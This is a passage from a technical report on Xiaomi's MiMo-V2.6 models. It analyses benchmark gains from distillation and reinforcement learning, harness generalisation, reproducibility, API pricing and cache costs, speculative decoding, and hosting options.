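| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 | Distillation |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 | Distillation |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 | Distillation |
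| MiMo General Bench (mini) | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | Distillation |
| MiMo Visual Coding (mini) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 | Reinforcement learning |

Distillation added 16 points on average, and reinforcement learning added between 7 and 8. On SWE-bench Pro, distillation accounted for 12.6 of the 15.6 points gained. Most of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's improvement on DeepSWE also came before reinforcement learning.

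On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the order is reversed, with distillation adding 10.1 points and reinforcement learning 15.7. But the benchmark has 89 tasks, each attempted once, and the model solved 24 before either stage, 33 after distillation and 47 after reinforcement learning. The difference between gains of 9 and 14 tasks could easily be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the total gain of 23.

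The Terminal-Bench gain is also surprising because the 52.8 seems to come from the model trained on about 1,000 office tasks, not the one trained on code. Xiaomi trained a separate model for each of the four fields and groups Terminal-Bench with the general tasks. The office-task model may have learned habits that help with any long job, such as checking a result before submitting it.

The public version of the small model is the distilled one, so its scores are those in the third column. No single model achieved all the scores in the fourth, because Xiaomi trained for each field separately. For the same reason, the small-model experiments don't test "You Only RL Once", which combines the fields in one run.

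The four MiMo tests deserve less weight than the public ones. Xiaomi built them from the same kinds of task as the training sets, and three of them show the table's largest gains from distillation. A model can improve much more on familiar kinds of task than on others. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, rose by only 1.1 points after distillation.

The distilled model's results on public tests of office work are still impressive for its size. After reinforcement learning, it scored 25.2 on JobBench, about the same as V2.5-Pro's 25.0, although V2.5-Pro has more than 100 times as many parameters. On AutomationBench it scored 30.3 and V2.5-Pro scored 16.0, but these scores are comparable only if Xiaomi used the same version of the test for both. V2.5-Pro remained well ahead on Toolathlon-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

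Xiaomi also tried the music tasks, and the score on its own music test rose from 45.7 after distillation to 52.5 after reinforcement learning. Xiaomi doesn't explain how it graded the compositions.

### The test with seven harnesses

In another experiment, Xiaomi trained the distilled model on coding tasks in four mini-harnesses at once. It then tested the model in those four and in three harnesses left out of this training (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent). The table shows the average score for each group.

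| Test | Harnesses | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Four used in training | 51.9 | 62.6 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three others | 54.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Four used in training | 27.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Three others | 27.2 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | Four used in training | 16.4 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
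| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | Three others | 13.8 | 51.3 | 55.2 |

Both stages improved the score in all 21 combinations of harness and test. Reinforcement learning added an average of 4.6 points in the four harnesses it used and 2.8 in the three others, so what the model learned carried over only partly. It carried over least in Claude Code on Xiaomi's own test, where the gain was only 1.8 points.

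Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to make the model less dependent on its harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the original Qwen model scored 24 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Distillation cut that gap to 7 points, and reinforcement learning left it at 7. On MiMo Code Bench (mini), the gap shrank from 15 points to 11 after distillation, then grew to 14 after reinforcement learning.

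Most of the change on SWE-bench Verified came from one mini-harness, where the original Qwen model scored only 36.4 and the distilled model scored 63.9. A jump that large suggests that Qwen could already solve many of the problems but had trouble with that harness's tools or instructions, and learned to handle them by imitating MiMo.

Xiaomi also trained a single-harness version of the small model, which scored 66.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't report how that version did in the other harnesses. The results therefore don't show that training in several harnesses is better than training in one. Making that comparison would take little compute relative to the main run, and outside researchers now have most of what they need to do it.

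### Could an outside group repeat the main run?

Nobody outside Xiaomi can repeat the main run exactly without the models it started from. The downloadable Pro and Flash have already been through reinforcement learning, so training them on the released tasks would only continue the run. A group could start from the public V2.5-Pro, which has the same language architecture, but it would have to do the mid-training itself. Without mid-training, the agent would start out much weaker, and the run could turn out very differently.

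Some of the other gaps are easier to fill:

| What is missing | Possible substitute |
|---|---|
| Most of the tasks | Public collections, or new tasks built with Xiaomi's published methods |
| The grader, an earlier version of V2.6 | The downloadable Pro |
| The data for the small model | New examples generated with Pro |
| Some settings, such as those of the length penalty | Trial and error |
| The hardware | Rented GPUs, at a cost of about $850,000 for a run like Flash's |

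Using Pro to replace the small model's 27.2 billion tokens of data would cost only about $24,000 at Xiaomi's price, plus the cost of the input and any discarded attempts. Finding enough different tasks would probably be harder than paying for the tokens.

Repeating the small-model experiments is much more realistic, since the starting model, the tasks and the software are all available. Coding and cybersecurity are the best places to begin, because tests and fixed rules grade the work the same way for every group. A model grades the office work and web design tasks, so a group that used a different grader could get different results even if everything else were the same.

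A working recipe is valuable because this kind of training often fails. Liu and colleagues tried two public training systems on only 160 coding tasks. In both, the model's success rate climbed to about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was that the software rewarded attempts in which the harness had silently corrected the model's badly formed tool calls. In their own system, they also had to fix how requests were distributed, because one copy of the model was handling 186 at a time while the others had 8. Spreading the work evenly cut the time per update from 22 minutes to under 12.

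The small model could also help answer questions that Xiaomi left open about the large ones. A university group could compare one mixed run with separate runs in each field, or train with and without a quality grader. The group couldn't test the effect of freezing the router, because Qwen3.5-9B isn't a mixture-of-experts model and has no router. Results from a small model don't always hold for one a hundred times larger.

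### Outside use so far

TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) counted the reinforcement learning resources as part of the release on September 22, although they weren't yet in the Hugging Face collection. The Vals AI audit is the clearest sign that outsiders have worked with the tasks, and it shows that publishing them lets other people find faults that Xiaomi's own checks missed. The audit also gives other groups a reason to clean the coding tasks before training on them.

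There is little public evidence so far that anyone outside Xiaomi has trained a model on the tasks or built on the 9-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues cite V2.6 as an example of large-scale training, but they used their own software and three other public collections of tasks. Their work is still a useful comparison because they also trained Qwen3.5-9B:

| | SWE-bench Verified, before | SWE-bench Verified, after | SWE-bench Pro, before | SWE-bench Pro, after |
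|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (reinforcement learning only) | 56.2 | 65.7 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| Xiaomi (distillation, then reinforcement learning) | 60.0 | 66.2 | 32.0 | 47.6 |

Liu and colleagues scored half a point below Xiaomi on SWE-bench Verified, using one machine with eight GPUs and no examples from a stronger model. The difference is not meaningful because they used a slightly smaller set of problems and a different harness.

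Xiaomi's version scored 8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. It had already reached 44.6 after distillation, before any training on the released tasks, so the lead comes mainly from MiMo's examples. For a group that wants a good small coding model, the distilled model may therefore be Xiaomi's most useful release besides Pro and Flash. The tasks are easier to replace because several similar public collections already exist.

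## API prices and inference speed

Most customers use V2.6 through an API, which lets their software send requests to a company's servers for a per-token fee. Xiaomi's API is slow but very cheap, especially for agents, because repeated input costs almost nothing. Xiaomi also sells a much faster version of Pro at ten times the price, and several other companies run Flash faster than Xiaomi does at the same price.

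### Prices per million tokens

The first three rows below come from Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), last updated on November 18. The Kimi and MiniMax prices come from the price-comparison site ModelIndex, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The DeepSeek prices come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Cached input is text the server has already processed, repeated at the start of a new request.

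| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | November 18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | November 18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed | $4.35 | $0.036 | $8.70 | November 18 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | October 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | October 23 |

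The cache discount is 99% for Pro and 98% for Flash. Xiaomi also halves the price of both models for batch requests. Batch requests suit jobs such as sorting 100,000 customer emails, but not agents, which need the result of each turn before starting the next. Web searches cost another $5 per 1,000.

V2.6 has the same prices V2.5 ended with, which were much lower than V2.5's original prices. On May 22, Xiaomi's *API Pricing* listed V2.5-Pro at $1.00 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $3.00 for output, and twice as much for requests of more than 256,000 tokens. Five days later, Xiaomi cut its prices by up to 99%, according to 新京报's *小米大模型上线新模式 推理速度突破1000 tokens/s* (2026). The 99% fits cached input in the longer requests, which went from $0.40 to $0.0036. Output became 71% cheaper, or 86% cheaper in the longer requests.

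IT之家 wrote that V2.6 costs between a twentieth and a sixtieth as much as foreign models of equal intelligence. That ratio is about right for the cost per index task, but the claim of equal intelligence is inaccurate. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 59 times as much as Pro in September and scored seven points higher.

### Why agents benefit most from the cache

Suppose each turn of an agent's session adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the hundredth 100,000. Together, the 100 requests contain about 5 million input tokens, but the full history is only 100,000 tokens long, so about 98% of the input is repeated. A session with twice as many turns would send about four times as much input.

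If the cache covers 95% of the input, the session costs this much on Pro:

| Part | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 4,750,000 | $0.0036 | $0.017 |
| Other input | 250,000 | $0.435 | $0.109 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.87 | $0.044 |
| Total | 5,050,000 | – | $0.17 |

Without the discount, the same session would cost $2.22, 13 times as much. The 5% of input that misses the cache accounts for almost two thirds of the discounted bill, and each additional percentage point that misses adds about two cents.

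The discount applies only if the beginning of the request stays exactly the same. If a harness puts the current time at the top of every request, the server must reprocess everything after it, and the session costs nearly the full $2.22. Putting information that changes at the end preserves the discount for everything before it.

The same session costs these amounts on the rival models:

| Model | With cache discount | Without it |
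|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.06 | $0.71 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.14 | $0.78 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.17 | $2.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | $0.74 | $6.80 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.95 | $10.50 |

New input costs about a third as much with MiniMax's model as with Pro, but this session is only three cents cheaper because cached input costs four times as much. The comparison uses the same number of turns and tokens for every model, though a stronger model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro might need fewer.

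Xiaomi can afford the discount partly because V2.6's hybrid attention keeps the cache small. Xiaomi also charges nothing to store new text in the cache, but describes this as a limited-time offer.

### Two figures for Pro's speed

Artificial Analysis listed Pro's output speed as 51 tokens per second on September 22, below the average of 67 for large open-weight models. A day earlier, Franzen had reported about 134 tokens per second and attributed the figure to the same firm.

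Artificial Analysis has defined output speed in two ways. Its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* counts only the time after the first tokens arrive. Its *Comparison of Models* divides the number of tokens by the length of the whole request, including the initial wait. If a server takes 6 seconds to begin and then sends 500 tokens at 134 per second, the request lasts 9.7 seconds, so the speed by the second definition is 51 tokens per second.

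That could explain the whole difference, but it is unclear which definition applies to each number. Xiaomi's servers may also have slowed as customers arrived after the release.

Newer data suggest that 51 tokens per second is closer to what a customer should expect. In early December, Artificial Analysis reported that Pro needs 36.1 minutes to write its output for an average index task on Xiaomi's servers, at a cost of $0.26 on version 5 of the index. At Pro's price, $0.26 buys at most 300,000 output tokens, or 138 tokens per second over 36.1 minutes. The actual speed must be lower because part of the $0.26 pays for input. It is about 69 tokens per second if output makes up half the bill, and about 35 if output makes up a quarter, as in the session above.

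Flash is even slower on Xiaomi's servers, at 61.6 minutes per task, although it uses far fewer parameters for each token. Measurements on other companies' servers, described below, suggest that Xiaomi's Flash service itself is slow, though Flash may also write more tokens per task.

Customers also wait almost 30 seconds on average for Pro's answer to begin, because the model reasons first. About 0.8% of requests fail. A failed request is a small nuisance in a chat, but an agent that makes 100 requests has about a 55% chance of at least one failure (if failures are independent), so its harness must be able to retry.

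### Speculative decoding

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Much of the time for each run goes into reading parameters from memory, so checking several tokens at once takes little longer than producing one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass.

Suppose Pro has written "The company paid this invoice" and the draft model proposes seven more tokens:

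"twice" · "," · "so" · "the" · "supplier" · "owes" · "us"

The first five guesses match Pro's predictions, but Pro predicts "should" instead of "owes" for the sixth. The software keeps the five, adds "should", and discards "us" because it followed a wrong guess. One pass of the main model produces six tokens in this example. A pass yields one token if the first guess is wrong and eight if every guess is right.

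Drafting doesn't make the text worse. *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains that when the main model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as without drafting. When the model chooses among several tokens at random, a different acceptance rule keeps their probabilities unchanged.

The average time per token is

(*T*draft + *T*verify) / τ

where *T*draft is the time for guessing, *T*verify the time for checking, and τ the average number of tokens that each round produces. If an ordinary pass takes 20 milliseconds, the model writes 50 tokens per second. If guessing takes 2 milliseconds, checking takes 22, and each round produces four tokens, the time per token falls to 6 milliseconds, or 167 tokens per second.

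Older draft models also wrote one token at a time, so a better draft model was usually slower. V2.6 follows the design in *DFlash* (2026), in which the draft model fills a block of blank positions at once. This is a form of diffusion, the approach behind many image generators. Diffusion models tend to write worse text than ordinary language models, but that matters less here because the main model rejects bad guesses.

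According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the draft model has only five layers and proposes seven tokens at a time. It can use the main model's internal representation of the text, so it doesn't have to process the text from scratch. It attends to at most 1,024 previous tokens, so drafting stays fast even late in a long session.

The original DFlash proposes 15 tokens, about twice as many as Xiaomi's seven, but the later guesses in a block add little. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right once the previous ones are, seven guesses produce an average of 4.2 tokens per round and 15 produce 4.9. The main model still has to check the extra guesses. *DScale* (2026) measured DFlash with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that checking took 83% of the GPU time and guessing only 11%. Xiaomi doesn't explain why it chose seven, but avoiding the extra checking is a likely reason.

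Users gain more speed on text whose next few tokens are easy to guess, such as a standard loop in a program, than on an unusual argument.

### UltraSpeed

Xiaomi says that MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed can write up to 20 times as fast as the normal version. It has not explained how this version works, but it did so for the previous one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), published in June, describes three measures:

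- storing the experts as 4-bit numbers;
- DFlash, with a draft model trained for long agent sessions and code;
- software from a team called TileRT, which Xiaomi and TileRT tuned to this particular model.

With these, V2.5-Pro wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single server with eight ordinary data-center GPUs. Other companies have reached such speeds with purpose-built chips. Xiaomi also published a comparison in which V2.5-Pro did about as well with 4-bit experts as with 8-bit ones. V2.6 already uses 4-bit experts, so its UltraSpeed version should lose little or no quality compared with normal Pro.

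Xiaomi's claim fits the lower of the two speed figures and the result from June, since 20 times 51 is about 1,000 tokens per second. Twenty times the higher figure, 134, would be almost 2,700, which Xiaomi has not claimed. No independent measurement of the V2.6 version seems to be public. For the V2.5 version, Vercel's *MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed* gives a range of 500 to 1,000 tokens per second, so "up to" probably describes a maximum that customers won't always get.

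The fast version of V2.5-Pro cost three times as much as the normal version in June, and Vercel was still selling it in September for $1.31 per million input tokens and $2.61 per million output tokens. The fast version of V2.6 costs ten times as much as normal Pro, including for cached input. A rough calculation of server costs shows why the price rose. One session that writes 1,000 tokens per second continuously earns about $31 an hour from output at the new price, compared with about $9 at the old one. A server with eight GPUs costs about $62 an hour, at the $7.70 per GPU-hour estimated from Xiaomi's training bill. Even at the new price, it has to run several fast sessions at once to cover its cost.

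The session in the earlier example would cost $1.69 on UltraSpeed instead of $0.17. Writing its 50,000 output tokens would take 50 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second, compared with 16 minutes at 51. The customer pays about $1.50 to save 15 minutes, or $6 per hour saved. That is a good deal if a programmer is waiting for the result, but a poor one for a job that runs overnight. UltraSpeed doesn't speed up the agent's tools, so if its test programs need 20 minutes in total, the job shortens from 36 minutes to 21.

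Xiaomi also suggests using UltraSpeed to try many solutions to a problem in the time one used to take. But a customer can run ten independent attempts at once on normal Pro for the price of one on UltraSpeed.

Other developers sell smaller speed increases. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the usual speed. Moonshot's high-speed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro costs twice as much as the normal one, except for cached input, which costs the same.

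Customers had to apply for a two-week trial of the V2.5 version in June, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* documentation mentions daily approvals, with priority for professional organizations. The V2.6 version is on the regular price list with no mention of an application, but capacity may still be limited.

### Other companies' servers

The license allows anyone to sell access to the models, so customers can also choose another host. On December 4, *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eight hosts for Flash and gave measured speeds for seven. The last column shows the cost of the earlier 100-turn session at each host's prices.

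| Host | Input / output price | Tokens per second | Uptime | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featherless | $0.063 / $0.20 | 563 | 96.9% | $0.09 |
| Cohere | $0.14 / $0.28 | 164 | 100% | $0.06 |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 / $0.28 | 123 | 92.4% | $0.06 |
| Tenstorrent | $0.165 / $0.33 | 89 | 100% | $0.08 |
| Venice | $0.14 / $0.28 | 65 | 82.5% | $0.06 |
| Darkbloom | $0.10 / $0.28 | 30 | 100% | Too long for its 66,000-token limit |
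| Xiaomi | $0.14 / $0.28 | 29 | 100% | $0.06 |

Xiaomi is the slowest of the seven providers, and Cohere charges the same prices but is more than five times as fast. Featherless has the lowest prices for new input and output, but it charges over four times as much as Xiaomi for cached input, so it is the most expensive choice for the example session.

The speeds are medians from short tests with about 10,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. They are a poor guide to speeds in sessions with hundreds of thousands of tokens. Featherless had been on the list for only nine days, so its 563 tokens per second may not last once more customers use it.

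Prices for Pro vary much more. The lowest on December 4 was $0.387 for input and $0.783 for output, about 10% below Xiaomi's. A month earlier, according to *PrimaLabs API Pricing* (2026), the host PrimaLabs charged $4.00 and $8.00, close to Xiaomi's price for UltraSpeed. PrimaLabs ran Kimi K3.1 Pro at 298 tokens per second, so it may be charging for speed, but nobody had measured how fast it ran MiMo.

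There are no public speed measurements for Pro on other hosts. Artificial Analysis measured V2.5-Pro, which has the same number of parameters, at 52.5 tokens per second on Zyphra and 47.3 on DeepInfra. About 50 tokens per second therefore seems normal for a model of this size on ordinary servers.

Customers should also check which version a host runs. The Flash listing links to the weights Xiaomi named "Flash-RL", and the same site lists "MiMo-V2.6-Flash-MOPD" separately at $0.25 and $0.50. MOPD is Xiaomi's distillation method, so the separate listing is further evidence that the "RL" weights predate the final distillation stage.

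### Running Pro on one's own machines

Pro's 4-bit experts take about 530 gigabytes, and the rest of the model adds perhaps 20 to 40, depending on its precision. All of this has to fit in fast memory. Each session also needs its own cache, about 5 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens and 51 for a million.

A typical machine for this is a server with eight data-center GPUs. Vultr's *How to Deploy MiMo V2.5 Pro on NVIDIA GPUs* splits the previous model across the eight GPUs of an NVIDIA HGX B200 server, which have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total. With V2.6-Pro loaded and a tenth of the memory left free, as in Vultr's setup, the server could hold roughly 140 sessions of 100,000 tokens or 14 of a million. Flash's weights need about 170 gigabytes, so two of these GPUs would be enough.

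Owning or renting the server rarely saves money at Xiaomi's prices. At $62 an hour, the server would have to complete about 360 of the example sessions every hour to match Xiaomi's price of $0.17 per session. It would have to generate about 5,000 tokens per second continuously while also processing all the input. A company whose programmers use the model only during working hours would pay for many idle hours. Cheaper GPUs would lower the threshold, but few companies have that much work for one model. The weights alone don't provide UltraSpeed's full speed either, because part of it depends on TileRT's software.

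Control over data is the better reason to self-host Pro. An agent using Xiaomi's API sends Xiaomi its whole history at every turn, including any source code, contracts or customer records it has opened. The cache discount also requires the server to keep a processed form of that history between requests. Franzen notes that this is a problem for organizations that are not allowed to use servers based in China.

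A host in another country can solve that problem without the expense of a private server, but the customer then has to trust the host. Buying from a company outside China isn't always enough, since Vercel, an American company, sells access to V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed under Xiaomi's terms and privacy policies. An organization with strict rules therefore needs to know which company runs the model as well as which one sells it.
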